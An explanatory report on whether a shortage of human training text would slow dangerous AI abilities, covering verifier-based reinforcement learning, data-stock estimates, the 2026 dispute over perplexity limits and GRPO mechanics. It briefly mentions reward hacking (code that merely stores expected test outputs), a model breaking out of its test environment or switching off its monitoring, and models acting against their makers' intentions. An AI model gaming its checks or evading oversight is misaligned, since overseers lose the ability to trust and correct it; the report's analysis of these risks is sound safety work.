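# Dangerous AI capabilities, automatic verifiers and the limit on human training text

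## The argument and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers train it in two main stages. First, it learns to imitate an enormous collection of text, nearly all of it written by people. Then it practises tasks while another program marks its attempts. The supply of human text is finite, and some forecasters expect developers to run out of usable human text around the end of this decade, a point usually called the data wall.

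Several researchers have given reasons to doubt that a "data wall", the point where developers run out of human text to train on, would slow the growth of dangerous AI abilities. It might do so if models learned only by imitating that text, but they can also practise on tasks that a program marks automatically. This practice can continue when the text runs out, and it works especially well in programming, mathematics and hacking. Some of the abilities that most worry safety researchers could therefore keep growing while a model's general knowledge levels off. Judging that argument takes some background on the two stages of training and on the programs that do the marking.

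### Imitation, then practice

The first stage is pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a recipe begins "Bring a large pot of salted water to the" and continues with "boil". If the model gave "boil" a probability of 60%, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise that probability. The standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, which is about 0.51 at 60% and 0.11 at 90%. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. Predicting recipes well requires grammar and some knowledge of cooking, and predicting a physics textbook requires some physics, so the model learns these things as its predictions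 improve.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, were trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens respectively, according to figures that Vladimir Nesov (2025) collects in *Slowdown After 2028*. This stage produces a base model, which developers usually train a little further to make its answers more helpful and less harmful.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. A child can learn to shoot a basketball without a written description of the right throw, by throwing, seeing whether the ball goes through the hoop, and repeating what worked. In this stage, a language model receives a problem and writes out a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The training procedure then changes the model to make similar reasoning more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong.

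Reinforcement learning was already producing programs that beat people at Atari games and Go in the 2010s. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner recounts in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that the turning point for language models came in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, the first of what the industry calls reasoning models. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies mainly enlarged pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and that reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024.

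Practice, however, starts with a base model already trained on human text, and a model that never succeeds at a task has no success to repeat. The Chinese company DeepSeek got its best results by first training its model to imitate thousands of long worked solutions.

### Programs that mark the work

The hoop in the basketball example does the job of a verifier, a program that automatically decides whether an attempt succeeded. Programmers have used one kind, the unit test, for decades. It runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a sorting function that receives 3, 1, 2 should return 1, 2, 3. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps.

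Hacking skill can be tested with capture-the-flag exercises. The organisers hide a secret string of characters, the flag, where only a successful intruder could read it. Anyone who submits the right string has presumably broken in, so checking an attempt takes a single comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses these exercises in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, along with longer simulations of multi-step attacks.

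These checks vary in strictness. A proof checker accepts almost no invalid proofs, though someone still has to state the theorem correctly. A unit test passes any code that returns the expected outputs, including code that just stores them. Earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning that takes its scores from a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An environment consists of the task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the verifier. Toner explains that if people had to mark every attempt, the company's grading budget would limit how much a model could practise, and hard tasks need expert graders. With a verifier, the main limit is computing power.

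She also distinguishes having a definite answer from being easy to verify. RLVR requires easy verification, and a definite answer alone isn't enough. Whether a chemical pathway yields a certain substance is a matter of fact, but finding out requires laboratory work. A poem that must satisfy a list of constraints has no single correct version, yet checking the constraints is easy.

### The argument in five steps

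The case that a data wall would leave dangerous abilities unconstrained has four premises and a conclusion. The strongest objection to each follows it.

1. Human text is finite, and pretraining will run short of it. Against this, developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times, which up to about five passes works nearly as well as fresh text.
2. RLVR draws its signal from a verifier and not from human text, so it can continue after the text runs out. But it may only bring out abilities that the base model already had, in which case human text still sets the ceiling.
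3. Cyber operations, software, mathematics and parts of AI research have verifiers. A verifier is of little use, though, unless the model can also rehearse the task cheaply, thousands of times, from the same starting point.
4. These subjects include the abilities most relevant to catastrophe. Yet biological weapons rank beside hacking among the dangers that companies watch for, and no program can establish that a pathogen would work.
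5. A data wall would therefore not hold those abilities back. Even so, reinforcement learning may need so much computing for each further gain that cost stops progress where a lack of text did not.

Not all of the objections support the hope that a shortage of text will slow the growth of dangerous abilities. If developers can stretch their text indefinitely, the supply of text won't limit progress, and dangerous abilities will grow along with the rest. The argument depends mostly on its second step. If practice can only bring out abilities that a model gained through imitation, then a limit on text also limits hacking ability. That limit may be distant, because nobody knows how much ability a base model holds that training has yet to bring out.

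### Which abilities the companies watch

The leading developers have given the vague phrase "most relevant to catastrophe" a more exact meaning in their safety frameworks. In these policies, a company names the abilities it watches for and the precautions it plans to take when a model acquires them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that an ability must meet before the company tracks it closely. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. That harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks three categories of ability that meet these conditions, each with two thresholds. "High" requires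 strong safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires safeguards during development.

The first category is biological and chemical capability. The High threshold covers giving a novice real help in making a known weapon. The Critical threshold includes helping an expert design a new agent as dangerous as the worst known pathogens. OpenAI includes this because such an agent could kill millions of people and society has few defences ready.

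In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. One worry is that a single actor could hack military or industrial systems. Another is that a model able to break out of its test environment or switch off its monitoring would weaken OpenAI's protection against every other risk.

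OpenAI calls the remaining category AI self-improvement. Its Critical level is full automation of AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The fear is that new abilities and risks could arrive faster than people can identify and contain them, to the point where people lose control of the system.

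On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later with a *Safety overview* describing stronger protections. That a model has met the threshold is evidence that the danger is real, but it does not show which stage of training produced the ability. The threshold may also change, since OpenAI is rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

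Other companies draw up similar lists, with some differences. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers cyberattack, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), and it adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the biological and chemical ones. Google judges cyberattack somewhat more manageable than the rest of the list might suggest, because defenders can automate too. It also has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. No existing program can easily and reliably check whether a real person has changed their mind. OpenAI also includes manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal requirements in California and the European Union.

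Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in sensitive positions, and for automated research in fields that could upset the balance of power between states. Of these fields, Anthropic currently measures only AI research. Its stated reasons are that AI research probably suits current systems and is easier to assess than other fields, and that fast progress in it could quickly bring on all the other threats.

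That preference for what is easy to assess, like OpenAI's requirement that a tracked ability be measurable, slightly weakens the fourth step of the argument. Companies are more likely to track abilities they can test, and those that are easy to test often have verifiers. Some of the overlap between "dangerous" and "verifiable" may therefore come from how the lists were made. This doesn't explain all of it, since companies track biology even though it is hard to test.

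### Who holds which part

The argument has no standard version. Its parts come from writers who were addressing other questions, and some of these writers doubt the parts that came from others.

The claim of a shortage comes from Nesov, who expects natural text to run out around 2029. He also has doubts about what comes after. In spring 2025, he saw signs that RLVR mostly brings out what a base model can already do, and no public evidence that it kept improving models beyond a modest amount of training. He allowed that much more computing might change this, as it had for AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go by playing against itself, and he expected the question to be largely settled by 2028.

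In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, the researcher Beren Millidge (2026) makes the boldest claim about hacking. He calls it "almost the perfect RLVR task" because there is endless software to practise on, and judging whether an attack worked is far easier than carrying one out. He labels the essay highly speculative. He accepts something close to Nesov's view of the mechanism but reaches a more alarming conclusion. He thinks that models have a great deal of unused capacity, that RLVR is extremely good at bringing it out, and that the scarce ingredient is well-made environments, which other laboratories and open-source developers can build for themselves.

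The main source for software and AI research is Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research (SWE means software engineering). He observes that a company can train a model against a verifier, and that the model can later write its own tests and correct its work until they pass. He does not extend this to AI research as a whole, because much of that work needs expensive experiments to check, or needs research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Taste has been improving more slowly, and he suspects that outside heavily trained subjects it comes mostly from pretraining. If he is right, a shortage of text could still slow AI research by holding back taste, even as coding improves.

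The laboratories hold the broadest version of the belief that models can continue through practice what they began by imitation. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel describes their bet that a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will acquire general skill at solving problems. Microsoft AI (2026) describes its own work along these lines, in which a system of data, environments, rewards and tests is used to repeatedly measure and improve models in a chosen subject. It calls this system a "hill-climbing machine". Patel doubts that the approach will work everywhere. He points out that ordering an item from a website is simple to verify, but a company cannot send a thousand copies of a model through the same live checkout. He thinks this partly explains why models learned to operate ordinary computer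 programs more slowly than they learned to code.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* suggests another way around the shortage of human text, in which AI systems design learning methods that need far less data, perhaps as little as a person needs. The shortage would then matter less for every ability, including those without a verifier, but this depends on AI research already going well.

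### Two questions to keep in view

Toner reduces much of the disagreement to two questions. In which subjects besides mathematics and coding can a program grade answers to hard problems? And how much does progress in the graded subjects improve performance in others?

She asked the two questions about AI progress in general, but they can also be used to sort the dangers. Hacking and software depend mainly on the first question, and in those fields the answer is already fairly favourable to the developers. Biological weapons and manipulation depend much more on the second, because a model would have to carry over skills from subjects in which it could practise. The skills most likely to carry over are habits such as noticing a mistake and going back, or breaking a problem into smaller pieces, which reasoning models seem to have learned from mathematics and code.

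Companies are also trying to extend the first answer by having one language model grade another. They can use this method for almost anything, from legal analysis to chemistry, but a grader without the experiment's results can be wrong about the chemistry. In 2025, Toner tentatively guessed that developers would find automatic grading for a few more fields, a small share of what people want from AI. Spillover would then let them cover many other fields with hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples each. Researchers have no good theory of why skill at one task carries over to another, and they cannot predict when it will.

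## How much human text is left, and what running out would limit

The standard estimate comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In 2024 they put the stock of usable public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. They were 90% confident that it was between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion, and 80% confident that developers would come to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how companies choose to build their models as well as on how much people have written.

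### Counting the text

In an earlier estimate, from 2022, Epoch AI counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use them up by 2024. It assumed that good training text had to be roughly half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Curated material is scarce, so this assumption kept the total small.

Two results from 2023 changed the estimate. Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than curated collections do. Because the web is much larger than those collections, this raised the count about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can read the same text several times and keep learning from it, which multiplied the effective supply by a further two to five. Together, these adjustments raise the estimate from 10 trillion to between 100 and 250 trillion,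 close to the published figure.

The figure of 300 trillion tokens therefore already allows for training on the same text more than once. The amount of distinct text is smaller, perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens if the same factor of two to five applies. Increasing the 300 trillion figure to account for several passes over the data would count the repetition twice.

Epoch AI estimated when the stock of human text would run out by combining two projections of training dataset size. One extended the past growth of datasets. The other projected how much computing power companies would have and calculated how much text a model trained with that much power would need.

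### From text to computing power

That second calculation uses the formula C = 6ND, where C is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

A company with a fixed computing budget can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that the best predictions come from about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴), or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI's own figure is 5 × 10²⁸, and it expected companies to reach that scale in 2028.

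The difference between those two figures is small compared with the uncertainty about the stock. At r tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has N = D/r parameters, so the training computation is C = 6ND = 6D²/r. Because computation grows with the square of the amount of text, a tenfold range in the stock means a hundredfold range in the computation needed to use all of it.

Companies often deliberately train models on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call overtraining. For the same amount of training computation, a smaller model trained on more text predicts slightly worse but is cheaper to run each time a customer uses it. Meta overtrained the larger version of its Llama 3 model by about a factor of ten. At 100 tokens per parameter, training a model with only 3 trillion parameters would use all 300 trillion tokens and take about 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations.

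Sparse models also need more text. In a sparse model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the model can be very large without a matching rise in computation. N in the formula counts only these active parameters. Nesov reads published experiments as showing that a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones uses computation about three times as efficiently as a dense model, but also needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter. With thirty times as many, both multiples rise to about six. He had estimated that models this sparse need about 240 tokens per active parameter.

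The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's central estimate and to both ends of its range. Each entry is the number of operations at which a single training run would use up the stock.

| Stock of text | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter | 240 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
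| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |

Epoch AI calculated that fivefold overtraining would bring exhaustion forward to 2027, and that hundredfold overtraining, which could make commercial sense if demand was high enough, would have brought it forward to 2025. The datasets that developers described in 2025 were far smaller than the whole stock of text; Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens were about an eighth of it.

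### How close developers are

The leading American companies keep the size of their datasets secret, but Anthropic gave a strong hint about its own on 4 December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had assumed the number was far higher. Training with 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 41 trillion at 100.

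The disclosure led Nesov to revise his estimates. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, down from his earlier guess of 650 billion, and that the best ratio for such models is about 60 tokens per parameter, down from 120. Multiplying the new figures gives 27 trillion tokens of training text, down from 78 trillion.

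This suggests the limit is further off, though perhaps only by a few years. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones probably used more computation. He guesses that its next big pretraining run, due in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. At 60 tokens per parameter, that one run would use about 120 trillion tokens, or 40% of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of human text. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so other companies may be closer to the limit.

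How soon companies run out of human text depends on how much they spend on computing power. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, mainly because companies kept spending more on each one. By 2028 such a system would cost about $140 billion and could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Companies cannot keep increasing their spending this quickly. Once they stop, growth will come only from cheaper hardware and slow to about 1.4-fold a year.

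A 2,000-fold increase takes six years at the faster rate and more than 22 at the slower one. Nesov later said in discussion that the second 2,000-fold increase would end in about 2045 rather than 2050, because growing revenue would let companies raise their spending somewhat. His projection assumes that RLVR fails to work at scale and nobody makes another breakthrough, and he did not particularly expect it to come true.

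If he is right about spending, text and money will run short at around the same time. Epoch AI expected the text to be used up by a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 500 times larger than a run of 10²⁶. Even if runs grew 3.55-fold a year, they would take about five years to reach that size, until the end of 2031. Sparse or overtrained models would use up the text sooner.

### Ways round the wall

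The easiest way to deal with a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. The limit of about five passes comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which up to about fifteen passes still helped somewhat. Quality can matter more than novelty. When the researchers kept only the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia and trained a model on it twice, the model did better than one trained once on the whole dataset.

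Those experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens, and the result may not hold for a collection forty times larger. A very large collection already covers common topics many times, and a model that has read a thousand explanations of photosynthesis gets little from reading them again. But it also contains facts that appear only once in a hundred billion tokens. A model may need to see such a fact several times to learn it, so repetition could still help with rare material after it has stopped helping with the rest.

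Nesov has worked out how a company might cope with too little text for its computing budget. If it needs 4.5 times as much text as it has, it can build a model about 2.1 times larger than would otherwise be best and train on the text about 2.1 times, since 2.1 × 2.1 is roughly 4.5. He expected the largest models of 2028 to be in this position. With enough text, they would have about thirty times the effective computing power of the largest models of 2026, and he guessed that the shortage would reduce this to about twenty. By 2031, he expected a fifteenfold shortfall, requiring about four passes through the text. He made these estimates before Anthropic's disclosure, so the dates may be too early, but they suggest that a shortage would slow pretraining gradually rather than halt it in a particular year.

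Private text is plentiful, but Epoch AI doubted that companies would use it on a large scale. Using instant messages raises legal problems, and the messages are scattered across competing platforms. Companies can more easily collect the code and conversations that people enter into their AI products, but outsiders do not know how much of this they use for training.

Images and video are another large source of training data. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a second of video is equivalent to about 30 tokens of text, so an hour would supply about 108,000. But the training method that works for text is hard to apply to images and video. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 65,000 of them, but there are too many possible next frames in a film to list. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, has argued that people and animals avoid this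 problem by predicting a simplified summary of what they will see. Researchers have yet to find an efficient way to make machines do the same.

Models can also write training text for other models. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that this synthetic text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow subjects such as mathematics and coding. This is probably partly because these subjects have verifiers. A program can check a million model-written solutions and discard the wrong ones before another model is trained on them, but errors in model-written essays on medieval history are much harder to remove. Synthetic text may therefore relieve the shortage most in subjects where models can already practise with verifiers.

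The remaining option is for models to learn more from each page, as people do. Epoch AI thought progress after 2030 would require new ways to do this, or better use of synthetic text and other media. It expected the effort to succeed, because companies had been spending far less on data than on computing and would reverse this if data became the obstacle.

### What the wall would limit

A shortage of training text directly limits how well a model predicts text. Researchers measure this by the average pretraining penalty on text the model has never seen, called the loss or log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

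Hoffmann and colleagues described how the loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part no model can remove, because writers are never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If the text runs out, D stops growing and the third term stops shrinking. A company can still enlarge the model without more text, which Epoch AI calls undertraining. In its simplified calculation, this could help as much as a further hundredfold increase in ordinary scaling before the gains level off.

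None of this shows how much a limit on prediction would hold back a model's other abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed that question in late 2026 because both wanted a way to slow AI development if it outran their ability to control it, not because of a shortage of text. They disagreed about what to measure.

### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, better prediction is the best sign that new and perhaps unforeseen abilities are coming. He proposed that developers agree on a level of perplexity and promise not to pass it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their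 models. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he also expected further transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reached about 0.68 to 0.70. That is a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

Alongside the proposal, OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own unpublished code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that log-perplexity on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, saw the results as rare confirmation from a secretive company that pretraining was still improving.

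Those figures show no clear sign of a data wall, but they are less informative about human text in general because the sample consists entirely of code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged the sample was small and that Toby Ord worried the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted that it was an artefact.

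Comparing companies is harder still, because each one splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total penalty of 12. If one company's software splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other's splits it into 15, the average penalty per token is 1.2 for the first model and 0.8 for the second, which makes the second look much better. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any agreed limit.

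*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Perplexity rewards confidence as well as correctness, so a model that grows more confident must also become correspondingly more accurate before its perplexity improves.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, and he thought this made it a poor basis for a limit. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The figures below are the ones Faisal reports.

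| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored well below it, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concluded that loss gives something like a minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum.

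He also thought companies could easily evade a limit by changing their training in ways that raised the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan's remaining objection, the one most relevant to the data wall, is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Another Chinese outlet, 凤凰网科技, reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed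 Limit* (2026) that companies could also use the waiting time to look for better ways to train.

A shortage of text would give companies much the same incentives as an agreed limit on loss, because both would make pretraining harder to improve without restricting reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right about how companies would respond, a shortage would push them towards reinforcement learning, which works best in mathematics, code and hacking.

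Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be a worthwhile start. But they find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for reinforcement learning and other later training to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably build even more capable ones without breaking the limit. How far reinforcement learning can go without a better base model is disputed. The most direct evidence comes from mathematics and is discussed below.

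OpenAI's record offers some support for both sides. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must have come from training after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration across the industry to about April 2024, roughly when reasoning models rose and developers turned to reinforcement learning. So abilities grew quickly for well over a year while OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved.

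In 2026, however, pretraining began to improve quickly again, and the largest advances yet in mathematics and hacking came in the same months. This fits Pachocki's view that better prediction makes new abilities possible. But companies were also expanding reinforcement learning, so the published figures don't show how much each contributed. If better pretraining was essential to those advances, a real shortage of text might have delayed them.

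Even then, the shortage would have to stop the kind of improvement seen in 2026, much of which seems to have come from better methods rather than much larger training runs. Nesov estimates that new techniques made pretraining computation about three times as effective. Whether such techniques also save text depends on how they work. A sparser model, for example, needs less computation but more text, so that kind of progress would make text run out sooner.

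## How training against an automatic verifier works

A shortage of human text would probably push companies towards reinforcement learning, but this may need human text too. The amount depends on how a model learns from its own attempts.

### One step of training

Most published work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a variant of it. The method repeats a short cycle:

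1. The training software picks a task, such as a competition problem with a known numerical answer.
2. The model attempts the task several times. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. Together they form a group of rollouts.
3. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The software works out how much better or worse each rollout did than the group as a whole. This number is the rollout's advantage.
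5. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

The changed model then attempts new tasks, and the cycle starts again. In practice each step covers many tasks at once.

The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r(q, o)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, q for a task, o for a rollout and r for the reward. E is the average over tasks and over the rollouts the model might produce. When the reward can only be 1 or 0, J is the model's success rate.

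For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where "mean" is the average reward in the group and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the model attempts a problem 8 times and 2 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

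Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake and then recovers, training makes the mistake more likely along with everything else in the rollout. Over many rollouts this should mostly even out, because mistakes appear more often in failed ones.

An older method, PPO, used a second neural network to predict how well an attempt would go, and compared the result with that prediction. The second network is typically as large as the model. GRPO compares the result with the group's average instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports that this roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training.

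### Keeping each change small

Eight attempts are a small sample, and a large change based on them could easily damage the model. GRPO's full objective therefore limits how far each update can go:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βD ]

Σᵢ adds up the terms for all G rollouts. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of rollout i under the current parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that generated it, so it starts at 1. The clip function replaces any number outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range, and ε is often 0.2. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a saved reference copy. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

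For the successful rollout with an advantage of +1.73, the objective rises as training makes the rollout more likely and ρ increases above 1. Once ρ reaches 1.2, making the rollout more likely no longer raises the objective. For a failed rollout, making it less likely stops raising the objective once ρ falls to 0.8. The model then has to produce new attempts before training can push it further.

This limit most restricts tokens that the model rarely chooses. *DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compares a token that the model chooses 1% of the time with one that it chooses 90% of the time. In one round, the rare token can rise only to 1.2%, while the common one has no effective limit. At that pace, the rare token would need about 22 rounds to pass 50%. The researchers raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare tokens could rise faster. They also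 dropped the penalty βD, because a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, so the best-known public example of this method is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a base model and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

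Each training step used 32 questions, and the model made 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Fixed rules set the reward. One rule compared the final answer with a reference answer, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. Another checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the required places. Neither rule tested whether the reasoning was sound. The team decided against grading these tasks with a neural network because models tend to find ways to exploit such graders during long training.

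The team measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer out of 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. As training went on, the model wrote longer attempts and more often checked its work and tried other approaches, although no rule directly rewarded these habits. Some of the gain came from doubling the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, which made accuracy jump.

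Other laboratories found the result hard to reproduce. *DAPO* reports that plain GRPO on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 30% on the same exam, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47% with that model. Several changes to the method raised accuracy to 50%. The last change, discarding every group in which all the attempts passed or all of them failed, raised it from 42% to 50%.

### Why the model must sometimes succeed

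If all 8 attempts at a problem fail, the average reward is 0 and every rollout's reward equals the average. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group, no matter how much computing the attempts took. The same thing happens if all 8 pass. (The standard deviation is also 0 in these cases, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. The table gives this chance for groups of 8.

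| Success rate on one attempt | Groups of 8 that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a success rate of one in 1,000, the model would need about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one useful group. Developers therefore look for tasks that a model can solve sometimes but not reliably. DeepSeek-R1-Zero already had 15.6% accuracy on AIME problems at the start of training. If every problem had been equally hard for it, a group of 16 attempts would have had a 93% chance of containing a success. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the chance would have been much lower for some.

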